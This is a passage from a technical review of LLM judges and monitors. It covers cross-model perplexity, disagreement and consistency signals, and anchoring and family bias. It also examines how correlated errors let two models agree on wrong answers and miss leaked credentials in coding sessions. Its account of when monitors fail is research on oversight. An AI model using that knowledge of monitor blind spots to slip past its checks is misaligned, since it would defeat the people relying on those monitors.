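Long answers may weaken CMP because it averages over every token. If the judge gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.9, CMP is 1.11. If one of those tokens is instead a wrong number with a probability of 0.001, CMP rises only to 1.15. Scoring only the final number on GSM8K, in a separate run with eight pairs, didn't solve this. The average AUROC was 0.62, compared with 0.66 for the full solution.

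### Asking the judge whether the answer is right

The comparison closest to a judge's confidence score was a baseline. Gorbett and Jana showed the judge the question and the proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and used the probability of the word "Yes". Other researchers call this method P(True). They also tried having the judge answer the question itself and checking whether the two answers matched. These are the average AUROCs for pairs in which the judge was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the primary model:

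| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with text | TriviaQA without text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary model's own entropy | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Judge's probability of "Yes" | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| CME | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| CMP | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Whether the two answers match | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy of ten primary answers | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

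Asking the judge was close to useless, and even its best result may not be reliable. The AUROC of "Yes" averaged 0.46 in the separate GSM8K run, but 0.63 for the same eight pairs in the main experiment. Gorbett and Jana don't explain the difference.

An MMLU answer is a single letter, so CMP is 1 divided by the judge's probability for the primary model's letter. Ranking answers by CMP is therefore the same as ranking them by the judge's confidence in them. The probability of "Yes" is also meant to measure that confidence, but its AUROC on MMLU was 0.52, compared with 0.75 for CMP. These judges' letter probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong that a direct question didn't elicit.

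Comparing the two models' answers identified wrong answers best on three of the four tests. It worked particularly well on GSM8K, probably because two models that both get a problem wrong rarely arrive at the same wrong number. On a multiple-choice exam, they can easily pick the same wrong letter. This method requires the judge to write its own answer, which takes much more compute than reading one.

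For a signal with only two values, "match" and "no match", AUROC is the average of two rates: the share of wrong answers it flags and the share of right answers it doesn't flag. When Qwen2.5-7B checked OLMo-7B on GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.92. If both rates were 92% and 160 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the system would flag 147 wrong answers and 67 right ones, so about 69% of its alerts would be correct.

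Some of the highest figures have less practical value. Comparing answers had an AUROC of 0.985 when Qwen2.5-7B checked Llama-1B on GSM8K, but Qwen solved 90% of the problems and Llama only 37%. An operator who has already run Qwen should normally just use its answer.

### Whether stronger judges do better

The poor results for P(True) come from small judges that had to give a verdict without reasoning first. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) has models reason before they judge a solution, because earlier work found that this gives more stable verdicts than multiple choice does. A current frontier model that reasons before judging would probably score much higher than 0.51 to 0.60.

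A judge may still grade poorly if it can't check the answer. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) had models grade 4,530 answers to numerical questions about perovskite solar cells, of which 20.4% were correct. Without the answer key, Claude Opus rejected 30.7% of the correct answers, and its kappa with the true grades was 0.557. Together, these figures imply that it accepted about 11% of the wrong answers, which would give its yes-or-no verdicts an AUROC of about 0.79. Two open models with 8 and 14 billion parameters could not reliably tell right answers from wrong ones without the key. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a kappa of 0.673 with the key, higher than Claude Opus's without it.

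The near-chance result doesn't carry over to strong judges, but a strong judge without the relevant evidence can do worse than a small judge that has it. Liu and colleagues found that judges' confidence in their own verdicts was less reliable when the error was a failure to follow instructions or faulty logic.

No published result shows whether CMP would still beat asking the judge directly when the judge is a frontier model. Operators often can't test this themselves, because CMP requires the judge's token probabilities for text that another model wrote, and many providers don't return them. Comparing the models' answers doesn't require these probabilities, so it works with any judge.

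### When the judge needs to be stronger

On MMLU, more accurate judges were not generally better at identifying wrong answers. The correlation between CMP's AUROC and how much more accurate the judge was than the model it checked was only 0.12, and some of the best results came from pairs of similar size but different families. Gorbett and Jana conclude that a judge with different training is enough, because models from different families make different confident mistakes.

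On TriviaQA with a supporting text, the correlation was 0.63. CMP averaged 0.78 for model pairs with a large difference in accuracy and 0.59 for pairs with a small one. Gorbett and Jana suggest that the judge must know facts that the primary model doesn't, and a model of similar size may lack the same facts. On GSM8K there was no clear trend.

CMP did worse than chance when Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers on TriviaQA with a supporting text. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 65% and 64%. CMP had an AUROC of 0.42, so it tended to score right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones, while the primary model's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute CMP's poor result to the judge sharing the primary model's failures.

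Across the four tests, five pairs consisted of models whose accuracies were within about 3 points of each other, and the primary model's entropy identified wrong answers better than CMP for all five. Two of these pairs were on MMLU, where CMP's AUROC was only 0.58 even though the models came from different families. So using a judge from a different family seems to be enough only if the judge is also somewhat more accurate than the primary model.

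Shared failures can't be the whole explanation. Qwen2.5-7B was 13 points more accurate than OLMo-7B on the same TriviaQA test, yet CMP's AUROC was still only 0.47 when Qwen checked OLMo's answers. Comparing the two models' answers gave an AUROC of 0.85, so Qwen didn't share most of OLMo's mistakes. Differences in wording may explain CMP's low score. If the judge gives "United States" a high probability but the primary model writes "America", CMP can be high even though the answer is right. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge this weakness, and CME, which is less sensitive to wording, reached 0.84 for this pair.

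A later study also casts doubt on choosing a judge mainly by its family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models with up to 405 billion parameters on claims known to be true or false. They used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

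### Agreement with itself and with other models

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, look for mistakes that a model repeats every time by comparing how similar a model's answers are to each other with how similar they are to other models' answers. If the primary model gives n answers r₁ to rₙ, and each of m other models gives n answers, the gap is

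gap = (1/n²) Σⱼ Σₖ s(rⱼ, rₖ) − (1/(mn²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ s(rⱼ, rₖ⁽ⁱ⁾),

where rₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ is answer k from model i, and s measures how similar two answers are in meaning. The first sum is the primary model's self-similarity and the second is its similarity to the other models. They then add the gap to the primary model's inconsistency, which is 1 minus its self-similarity, to get a total uncertainty score. Three invented cases show how these scores behave:

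| Case | Self-similarity | Similarity to other models | Gap | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, and the others agree | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Consistent, but the others answer differently | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Inconsistent, and the others answer differently | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The gap shows when a model consistently gives an answer that other models don't share. It can't distinguish a well-supported answer from a scattered set of guesses, but the total of the two parts can. Self-similarity cancels out when they are added, so the total is 1 minus the similarity to the other models.

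Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks: seven question sets, mathematics, translation and summarization. When the primary model was very self-consistent, wrong answers had larger gaps than right ones, even among the most consistent 5% of cases. This difference shrank as self-consistency fell.

The gap alone was a poor general-purpose signal. With a good signal, a system that answers the least uncertain questions first should start with a low error rate. By this measure, the gap did worse than the primary model's inconsistency on seven of the ten tasks, while total uncertainty did better than both on all ten. Total uncertainty and inconsistency normally used ten sampled answers each, so the comparison between them was fair in terms of compute. The largest gain in average AUROC was 0.15, on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several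 documents.

The method also helped larger models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. For GPT-4o, AUROC rose from 0.59 with inconsistency to 0.70 with total uncertainty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it rose only from 0.53 to 0.58.

Disagreement between answers is most useful when there is one right answer. It was least useful for summaries, because two good summaries of the same article can be quite different. Code has the same problem. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a software translation project in which the first unnoticed error in an accepted translation was found because a second model, which was being tried to save money, produced code that behaved differently. The researchers treat such a difference as strong evidence that the code should be checked, but not that either version is wrong.

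### Checking only the uncertain answers

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, save money by using a second model only when the primary model's consistency is in the middle range:

1. The primary model answers the question ten times, and a small language model estimates how well each answer supports the others.
2. If the answers are very consistent, the system accepts the primary model's answer. If they are very inconsistent, it flags the answer as wrong.
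3. Otherwise, the second model answers the question ten times too, and the system flags the primary model's answer if the two sets of answers are too different.

Methods that rely only on self-consistency seem to have little room to improve. A neural network trained to extract as much information as possible from the primary model's repeated answers did little better than the best existing methods. Adding the second model's answers raised the best achievable performance, even when the second model was weaker.

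The experiments covered 20 pairs of models and three sets of factual questions. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, the average AUROC gain reached 0.07 to 0.10, depending on the dataset. Skipping 13.5% to 28% of the calls to the second model preserved 95% of that gain. Calling some weaker second models on an intermediate share of the questions worked better than calling them on every question.

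Hamidieh and colleagues criticize this rule because it never checks the answers on which the primary model is most self-consistent, which is where they found the gap most useful. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports results for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of the model's repeated answers agreed. The majority answer was wrong on 48% of those questions, only slightly below the model's overall error rate of 52%. A system that accepted these answers without a check would miss most of GPT-4.1's mistakes.

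The two results conflict less than they seem to. To keep 95% of the gain, Xue and colleagues had to call the second model on 72% to 87% of questions, so their "middle range" covered most of them. They also chose the thresholds using questions with known answers. An operator whose primary model is often consistently wrong could set the lower threshold so that very few answers go unchecked. The rule becomes risky when the budget allows few calls, or when the thresholds come from easier questions than the system handles in use.

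Xue and colleagues used GPT-4 to decide which answers were correct, and Hamidieh and colleagues used Llama-3-70B. If these grading models make some of the same mistakes as the models they grade, the results will look better than they should.

### A judge that is almost the same model

The second model can also be a slightly altered copy of the first. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) stored the weights of two small Qwen3 models with fewer bits, which saves memory but changes some answers. They gave 8,398 multiple-choice questions to an 8-bit copy and to copies with 3 to 6 bits. They mainly measured disagreement as 1 minus the lower-precision copy's probability for the 8-bit copy's answer.

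Disagreement between the models added almost no useful information to the 8-bit copy's own entropy, which requires no extra computation. For the model with 0.6 billion parameters, AUROC on the test questions was 0.684 for disagreement and 0.682 for entropy, and using both raised it by only 0.009. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.766 and 0.767. The smaller model's disagreement score had a rank correlation of 0.83 with its entropy, so the two scores mostly contained the same information.

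Making the copy more different didn't help, because it also made the copy less accurate, and a useful judge needs to be both different and competent. With 3 bits, the small model's copy was right on 24.6% of questions, about the same as guessing, and it disagreed with the 8-bit copy on 74%. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between their probabilities had an AUROC of 0.41, so errors were slightly less likely when the two disagreed more. A copy that answers almost at random differs most from the 8-bit copy when the 8-bit copy is confident, and confident answers are more often right.

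Khan and T got a better signal by asking the 8-bit copy again, with each answer option moved to a different position, than by asking a lower-precision copy. The AUROC was 0.732 for the smaller model and 0.809 for the larger one. Asking the 8-bit copy again cost about a third more than using the best lower-precision copy.

In their results, using a probability also worked better than checking only whether the answer changed. For the smaller model, 1 minus the new probability of the original answer reached 0.732, compared with 0.657 for the yes-or-no check. The Jensen-Shannon divergence over all the options reached 0.650, probably because it also counts changes among options that the model didn't choose.

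### Combining several signals

Bouchard and Chauhan combined several confidence scores into a weighted average and chose the weights using graded answers. The scores came from the consistency of repeated answers, token probabilities and judges. They used GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, with 1,000 questions from each of six datasets and 15 extra answers per question.

The judges usually performed worst. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, the best judge had an AUROC of 0.51 for Gemini's answers, compared with 0.88 for the best consistency score. Each judge could only rate an answer as correct (1), incorrect (0) or uncertain (0.5). Because the models are old and the judges had only three possible scores, these results are weak evidence about current judges.

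The weighted average ranked first or second by AUROC on four of the six datasets, but its gains over the best individual score were small. Bouchard and Chauhan also report F1 for identifying Gemini's correct answers. F1 combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1. The weighted average had a higher F1 than the best individual score only on GSM8K, at 0.62 against 0.58. It tied on two datasets and was slightly lower on three.

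That comparison is a little unfair, since the best individual score differed between datasets and an operator wouldn't know in advance which one was best. The main benefit of the average is that the operator doesn't have to guess which score will work. How the scores are combined also matters, since combining them with logistic regression did worse than most of the individual scores.

Adding signals helps little if they contain the same information. In Khan and T's study, combining the small model's confidence with the reordered options gave an AUROC of 0.742, and adding disagreement between precisions raised it only to 0.743. In Ding's small test on 50 GPQA questions, a combination of self-consistency, stated confidence and P(True) had a correlation of 0.30 with correctness, compared with 0.31 for self-consistency alone.

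### What the experiments show about a confidence gap

The studies differ in what they compared:

| Study | Answers | Token probabilities | Confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and Jana | Whether the two models' answers match | The judge's probabilities for the primary model's words | The judge's probability of "Yes", with no comparison to the primary model's |
| Hamidieh and colleagues | Similarity of sampled answers within and between models | No | No |
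| Xue and colleagues | Consistency of sampled answers within and between models | No | No |
| Khan and T | Whether the two copies' answers match | Both copies' probabilities for the options | The difference between the copies' margins, as one candidate |
| Bouchard and Chauhan | Consistency of the primary model's answers | The primary model's only | A weighted average that includes judges' scores |

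None of these papers tested the difference between two models' confidence in the same answer. Khan and T came closest with one of their five candidate scores, the 8-bit copy's margin minus the lower-precision copy's. A margin is how far a copy's top answer is ahead of its second-ranked answer. The two copies may have different top answers, so the difference between their margins isn't quite a difference in confidence in one answer. On the questions used to choose a score, this margin difference did worse than 1 minus the lower-precision copy's probability for the original answer.

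Most of the strongest signals in these experiments don't use the primary model's confidence. CMP depends only on the probability the judge assigns to the answer, and total uncertainty depends only on how much the models' answers differ. Subtracting the primary model's confidence from such a signal could make it worse if that confidence is mostly noise.

Models may state different levels of confidence without those differences showing which answers are correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to guess which answer a teenager had written and to state their confidence from 0 to 100. Average confidence ranged from about 62 for one model to 88 for another. Recalibration can remove that difference, but the scores contained little useful information about correctness. The correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, and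 it was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o. The task is unusual and very hard, so confidence may be more informative on other tasks.

To test whether disagreement helps, an operator can compare the AUROC of the score gap with that of the judge's score alone on a few hundred answers known to be right or wrong. If the gap isn't better, an alert based on the judge's score is simpler and doesn't require putting the two models' scores on the same scale.

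## Why two models can agree and both be wrong

A system that alerts when the two models disagree will miss a wrong answer if both are confident that it is right. If the system instead alerts when they agree, it will send a false alarm when both mistake a dummy password for a real one, and the judge's agreement will make that alarm look well supported. How often the models share errors like these depends on how independent they are.

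A judge that is shown the primary model's answer or confidence when it scores may follow it, which would make the two models less independent. Even models that never see each other's output can make the same mistake if they learned the same false claim in training. An operator can change what the judge is shown by editing its prompt, but changing what the judge has learned requires choosing or training a different one.

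### What the judge sees

| What the judge receives | What it can add | How it can repeat a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | Its own answer, which the primary model can't influence | Both models learned the same false fact |
| The question and the primary model's answer | A check of that particular answer | A plausible answer steers the judge's reasoning |
| The answer and the primary model's score | Little, since code can compare the scores without the judge | The judge's score moves with the primary model's |
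| The answer and its source material | Evidence that the judge doesn't have to remember | The source is wrong or incomplete |

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that random scores labelled as genuine earlier evaluations shifted the results of seven out of eight judge models, by 0.09 to 0.71 standard deviations. The main test used only 20 tasks with one answer each, so the sizes of these shifts may not carry over to other work. In a separate test of GPT-4.1 on 441 industry samples, adding a warning to the prompt brought the average effect on accuracy to zero, give or take about 5 percentage points.

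A real primary model's score isn't random, so a judge that moves its own score towards it may become more accurate. But the judge's agreement then adds less evidence, so it is safer to leave the primary model's score out of the judge's prompt.

The wording of an answer may reveal the primary model's confidence to the judge. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every judge it tested, including GPT-4o, was biased against answers containing phrases that express confidence or doubt, and more strongly against doubt. Those judges are now old. If the primary model writes "I'm not sure, but 1941" and gives a low confidence score, the judge may also give a low score because of the wording. The two scores then agree even though the judge has added no evidence about the year. An operator can avoid this problem by removing such phrases before the judge reads the answer.

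### Giving the judge the source

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that was asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. It retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer, although one gave a price range per square foot. In three separate runs, a judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong. When it also saw the passages, it found the error and cited the price range.

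On seven public benchmarks, the researchers changed the information they gave the judge while keeping the judge and its instructions the same. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,100 claims from one of the benchmarks, LLM-AggreFact. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it doesn't flag, so 0.5 is chance. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Using the most expensive judge, which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, didn't make up for the missing document.

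A reference answer, meaning an answer already known to be correct, was a good substitute for the source on some tasks and a bad one on others. These are Gemini 2.5 Flash's results:

| What the judge saw besides the output | News summaries | Short answers to questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Reference answer | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Both | 0.618 | About 0.90 |

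A short question usually has one right answer, so a reference is enough to check a response, but a news article has many acceptable summaries. The judge flagged 31% of correct sentences when it was given only the article, and 70% when it was also given a reference summary. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge treated facts missing from the reference as errors.

In the short-answer test, the judge surprisingly flagged more correct answers when it saw the question (54%) than when it saw only the answer (20%). The prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not explain the whole difference. Seeing the question may have led the judge to recall its own answer and use it as the standard. If so, it would miss any error that both models had learned in training.

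Giving the judge the right source lowered its false complaints from 12.4 to 7.5 per error-free answer, but giving it a source for a different question raised them to 20.9. When the judge saw only the three sentences nearest each claim, which made up 11% of the source, it still found 98% of the errors it had found with the full source, though it made slightly more false complaints. The source helped much less with some dialogues and long documents.

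The study shows that a judge without the source misses many errors it could otherwise find. If the primary model is confident, each of those misses is a shared error, but the study didn't measure whether the judges shared errors with the models that wrote the outputs. A source can also cause shared errors, because two models that read the same out-of-date document may both confidently repeat its errors.

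The missing information matters even more when an alert goes back to the primary model as feedback, as it can in Watcher. In one of the researchers' tests, models revised their responses after feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, and the share of instructions they satisfied fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the models to revise without giving them feedback raised the share from 84% to 87%.

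### Judges and their own family's answers

A judge may also accept a wrong answer because it resembles what the judge would have written. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* tested this with 37 models on nine sets of tasks, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions.

The judges were biased towards accepting wrong solutions from themselves and from models in their own family. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted a larger share of their own and their family's wrong solutions, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families. So a stronger judge isn't necessarily better at finding mistakes made by models in its own family.

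For 12 of the models, the researchers also measured how similar each pair's written solutions were. The judge accepted more wrong solutions when the pair's solutions were more similar, even if the two models came from different companies. Where possible, an operator should check how similar the models' answers are, as well as which companies made the models.

A judge helped most with mathematics and logic, where checking a solution, such as a completed Sudoku, can be easier than finding one. Checking a fact from memory takes the same knowledge as answering the question, so a judge that never learned the fact is little help.

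### The rate of shared false acceptance

Gorbett and colleagues give an exact formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts. The share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the error correlation, here the Pearson correlation between two variables that are 1 when a model accepts a false claim and 0 when it doesn't. The product p₁p₂ is what independent errors would produce, and the other term is the effect of correlation. In the detection setting, the false claim is "a password leaked" in a clean session, so p₁ and p₂ are the models' false alarm rates. In the answer setting, the false claim is "this answer is correct", and accepting it means giving a wrong answer high confidence.

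The two error rates also set limits on the shared rate, whatever the correlation:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ shared rate ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

Two models can't share more errors than the more accurate one makes, and they must share some if their error rates on the same claims add up to more than 100%. For example, if one model accepts 70% of false claims and the other accepts 50%, the share that both accept is between 20% and 50%.

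Suppose the first model accepts 10% of false claims and the second accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time, and the first model exposes 90% of the second's errors by disagreeing. At a correlation of 0.3, both accept about 2.5% of false claims, and the first model exposes only about half of the second's errors. When the overlap reaches its maximum of 5%, the first model exposes none of them. The correlation is then only 0.69, because models with different error rates can't have perfectly correlated errors. An operator could wrongly infer from this figure that the first model still catches some of the second's errors.

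### The alert example with correlated errors

In the earlier example, the system alerts only when both models flag a session. Each model flags 5% of the day's 9,900 clean sessions and 90% of the 100 with a leak.

Instead of independent errors, suppose the correlation is 0.3 among the clean sessions and also among the leaky ones. Both models flag this share of the clean sessions:

0.05² + 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.01675.

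That is about 166 of the 9,900. The same formula gives the share of leaky sessions that both flag:

0.9² + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.837.

That is about 84 of the 100, so precision falls from 77% to about 34%.

| Error correlation | False alerts per day | Leaks found | Precision | Leaks both models miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 81 | 77% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 72 | 82 | 53% | 2 |
| 0.3 | 166 | 84 | 34% | 4 |
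| 0.6 | 307 | 86 | 22% | 6 |
| 1 | 495 | 90 | 15% | 10 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the false alerts. Independent models rarely flag the same clean session, so a small tendency to make the same mistakes has a large effect. The number of leaks found rises slightly because both models tend to flag the same leaks, but the number that neither model flags also rises.

Correlation also makes the judge's agreement much weaker evidence of a leak. The primary model's flag multiplies the odds of a leak by 0.9/0.05 = 18. If the models are independent, the judge's flag multiplies them by another 18. At a correlation of 0.3, among sessions the primary model flagged, the judge flags 93% of the leaky ones and 33.5% of the clean ones, so its flag multiplies the odds by only 0.93/0.335 ≈ 2.8.

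### Finding shared errors without an answer key

An operator normally needs labelled cases to measure the correlation. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without labels, by asking both models about pairs of contradictory claims. For example, exactly one of these claims is true:

- "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two."
- "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two."

If both models accept two claims that can't both be true, they must share an error, and we can tell this without knowing which claim is false. The fraction of pairs on which this happens is called the consistency floor, because the true rate of shared false acceptance can't be lower.

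Suppose two models evaluate 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. The rate of shared false acceptance is 10%, and the floor is 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model rejects the true claim. If both reject it, their verdicts are consistent but wrong, and without labels, we can't distinguish them from correct agreement.

The study had 15 models from five families judge fixed claims that none of them had written. The claims came from five datasets covering simple facts, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one text implies another, and the sentiment of film reviews. The researchers took verdicts from each model's probability of answering "Yes" and from two types of classifier that read its activations.

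With a threshold of 0.5, the models answered "Yes" far too often, and both models in a pair accepted the same false claim 30.2% of the time on average. The researchers then raised each model's threshold until it accepted as many claims as one of the classifiers did. This lowered the shared rate to 13.3%, compared with 9.1% for that classifier. The classifiers did better because they were more accurate. Their errors were no more independent than those in the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.25.

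The more useful number for an operator is how often a claim is false when both models accept it. With the corrected thresholds, this rate was between 8% and 37% for the median pair of models on three datasets, while the consistency floor alone could prove a rate of between 2% and 11%. On simple facts, the median pair's rate was below 3%. Half the claims in this test were false, so these figures would change with a different base rate.

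The floor works best for models that often contradict themselves. At the original threshold, it caught 71% to 98% of the models' shared false acceptances, but with the corrected thresholds it caught only 30% to 78%. JEV's probabilities for two opposing claims usually add up to nearly 1, so it would rarely accept both. If JEV were one of the models, the floor would probably be close to 0, even if it shared many mistakes with the other model.

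To use this method on coding sessions, an operator could ask both models whether "the session exposed a working, private credential" and, in a separate call, whether "the session did not expose a working, private credential". This doubles the number of calls. The guarantee fails if the wording allows both claims in a pair to be true or both to be false.

The floor measures how common some shared errors are, but it doesn't show which of the consistent agreements are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues therefore ranked the claims that both models accepted by the lower of the two confidences. With the classifiers' confidence, this ranking identified false claims with an AUROC of 0.77 or 0.71, depending on the type of classifier. With the models' own "Yes" probabilities, the average AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.69, depending on the dataset. Using the better classifier's confidence alone worked slightly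 better than using the lower of the two. So confidence can help a reviewer decide which agreements to check, but most of that help may come from the better model alone.

### Whether a judge from another family helps

Choosing a judge from another family reduced the correlation in this study but barely changed the rate of shared false acceptance. That rate varied much more between pairs of models, ranging from 0.5% to 29%.

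The product term explains why the benefit was so small. Each model accepted roughly a fifth of the false claims, so even independent models would both have accepted about 4% or 5% of them. Lowering the correlation can't reduce that part. Choosing the least correlated pair sometimes led to more shared errors, because those models were less accurate. On the simple facts, the least correlated pair shared errors on 4.9% of false claims, compared with 0.6% for the best pair.

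The correlation term matters more when both models have low error rates. In the alert example, independent models would both be wrong in only 0.25% of the cases where a false alarm is possible. Reducing the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, as in the study, would cut false alerts from 194 to 147 a day and raise precision from 30% to 36%. The study doesn't show whether models this accurate would have the same correlations, but the small benefit it found isn't a good reason for operators of low-error systems to avoid trying another model family.

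These results are compatible with Gorbett and Jana's experiments, where cross-model perplexity reached an AUROC of 0.90 for two models from different families. A judge can be good at separating wrong answers from right ones and still miss many of the wrong ones.

Suppose the primary model gets 400 of 1,000 answers wrong. A judge that rejects 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones has an AUROC of 0.80. It catches 280 of the wrong answers but accepts the other 120, along with 540 right ones, so 18% of the answers both models agree on are wrong.

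The earlier experiments also don't show that another family is better than the same one. When a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters answered the questions, Gorbett and Jana checked it with both a larger Llama model and a Qwen model:

| Test | AUROC with Llama-3-8B as judge | AUROC with Qwen2.5-7B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| TriviaQA without text | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| GSM8K | 0.65 | 0.65 |

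The judge from the same family did at least as well on all three. On TriviaQA it was also more accurate than Qwen (67% compared with 59%), which probably explains some of the difference.

The strongest evidence for using a judge from another model family comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, where the judges read solutions written by other models. A bias towards familiar reasoning can affect such a test, but not one in which the models judge fixed claims that neither wrote. A judge from another family is therefore a sensible default for grading the primary model's own writing, but it is less important when both models independently inspect the same coding session. In either case, accuracy and shared errors measured on the operator's own cases are a better guide than model family.

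### Accurate models make similar mistakes

Better models make fewer errors, but their remaining errors tend to be more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set of questions, most with ten options, the rate among 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

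These percentages measure how often two models' wrong answers match on questions that both got wrong, which is different from the correlation in the formula above. Two wrong verdicts on a yes-or-no claim always match.

On the four-option questions, two models were 2 percentage points more likely to choose the same wrong option if they came from the same company. Accuracy mattered more, and raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation added more than 5 points. In an extreme case, two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

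Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, with its answers as the answer key for the others. The judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

For example, a judge model might answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the primary model might get 60 of those 80 right. Both are wrong on the remaining 20 questions, and their answers match on 12 of them. The judge therefore marks 72 of the primary model's answers as right, although only 60 are. An alert raised whenever the two answers differ would catch 28 of the primary model's 40 errors and miss the other 12.

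The reverse happens when the primary model is more accurate than the judge. The judge marks the primary model wrong on every question that only the primary model gets right, so the primary model's measured accuracy is too low. In an alert system, these grading errors become false alarms.

### When the most confident verdicts are wrong

JEV writes no text, so it seems very different from a language model that reasons before giving a verdict. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether the two kinds of judge also make different mistakes. They compared JEV with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which rated the same material without seeing JEV's verdicts.

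The researchers took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of essays, dialogues and other texts that people had rated. Three judges each gave a verdict on all 84 errors, and 242 of the 252 verdicts (96%) matched JEV's wrong rating.

If the judges' errors had been independent, the expected figure would have been 50%. That baseline is high because it already includes the overlap that comes from judges being generally too harsh or too lenient. For each of JEV's errors, the researchers counted how often the language model gave the same wrong rating to other texts with the same criterion and human rating. The overlap above 50% therefore comes from something about the particular texts.

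More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 95% of the errors, and the original three repeated 97% when they reasoned for longer. The language models also repeated 87% of the most confident errors made by another decision model, Perplexity's Decider, compared with 48% expected.

Some of these errors may be matters of opinion. The raters disagreed with each other on 62 of the 72 confident JEV errors that several people had rated. They may also have followed conventions that the judges' instructions didn't mention. But either way, a system that compares JEV with one of these language models would have the same problem, because the judges would agree with each other and not with most of the raters.

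Shared training data could also lead two models to the same wrong answer. Decider's training data includes examples labelled by GPT-5.6 Sol, a model closely related to Luna. JEV's makers haven't published its training data.

The overlap was also highest where JEV was most confident. The language models repeated between 81% and 93% of all JEV's errors in the top confidence band, depending on the set of texts. An alert based on disagreement treats high confidence from both models as safe, so it would miss most of these errors. The overlap is also one reason why sending only JEV's uncertain verdicts to a language model adds little accuracy.

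### Nine judges with two votes

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. The estimate that nine judges are worth about two independent ones comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Kohli used a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965 for surveys in which people from the same group give similar answers:

effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)r),

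where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. The formula gives the number of independent judges whose averaged scores would be as variable as those of the k correlated ones. If r is 0, all k votes count fully. If r is 1, the whole panel is worth one vote.

The nine judges came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer for each of 1,000 pairs of sentences. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes.

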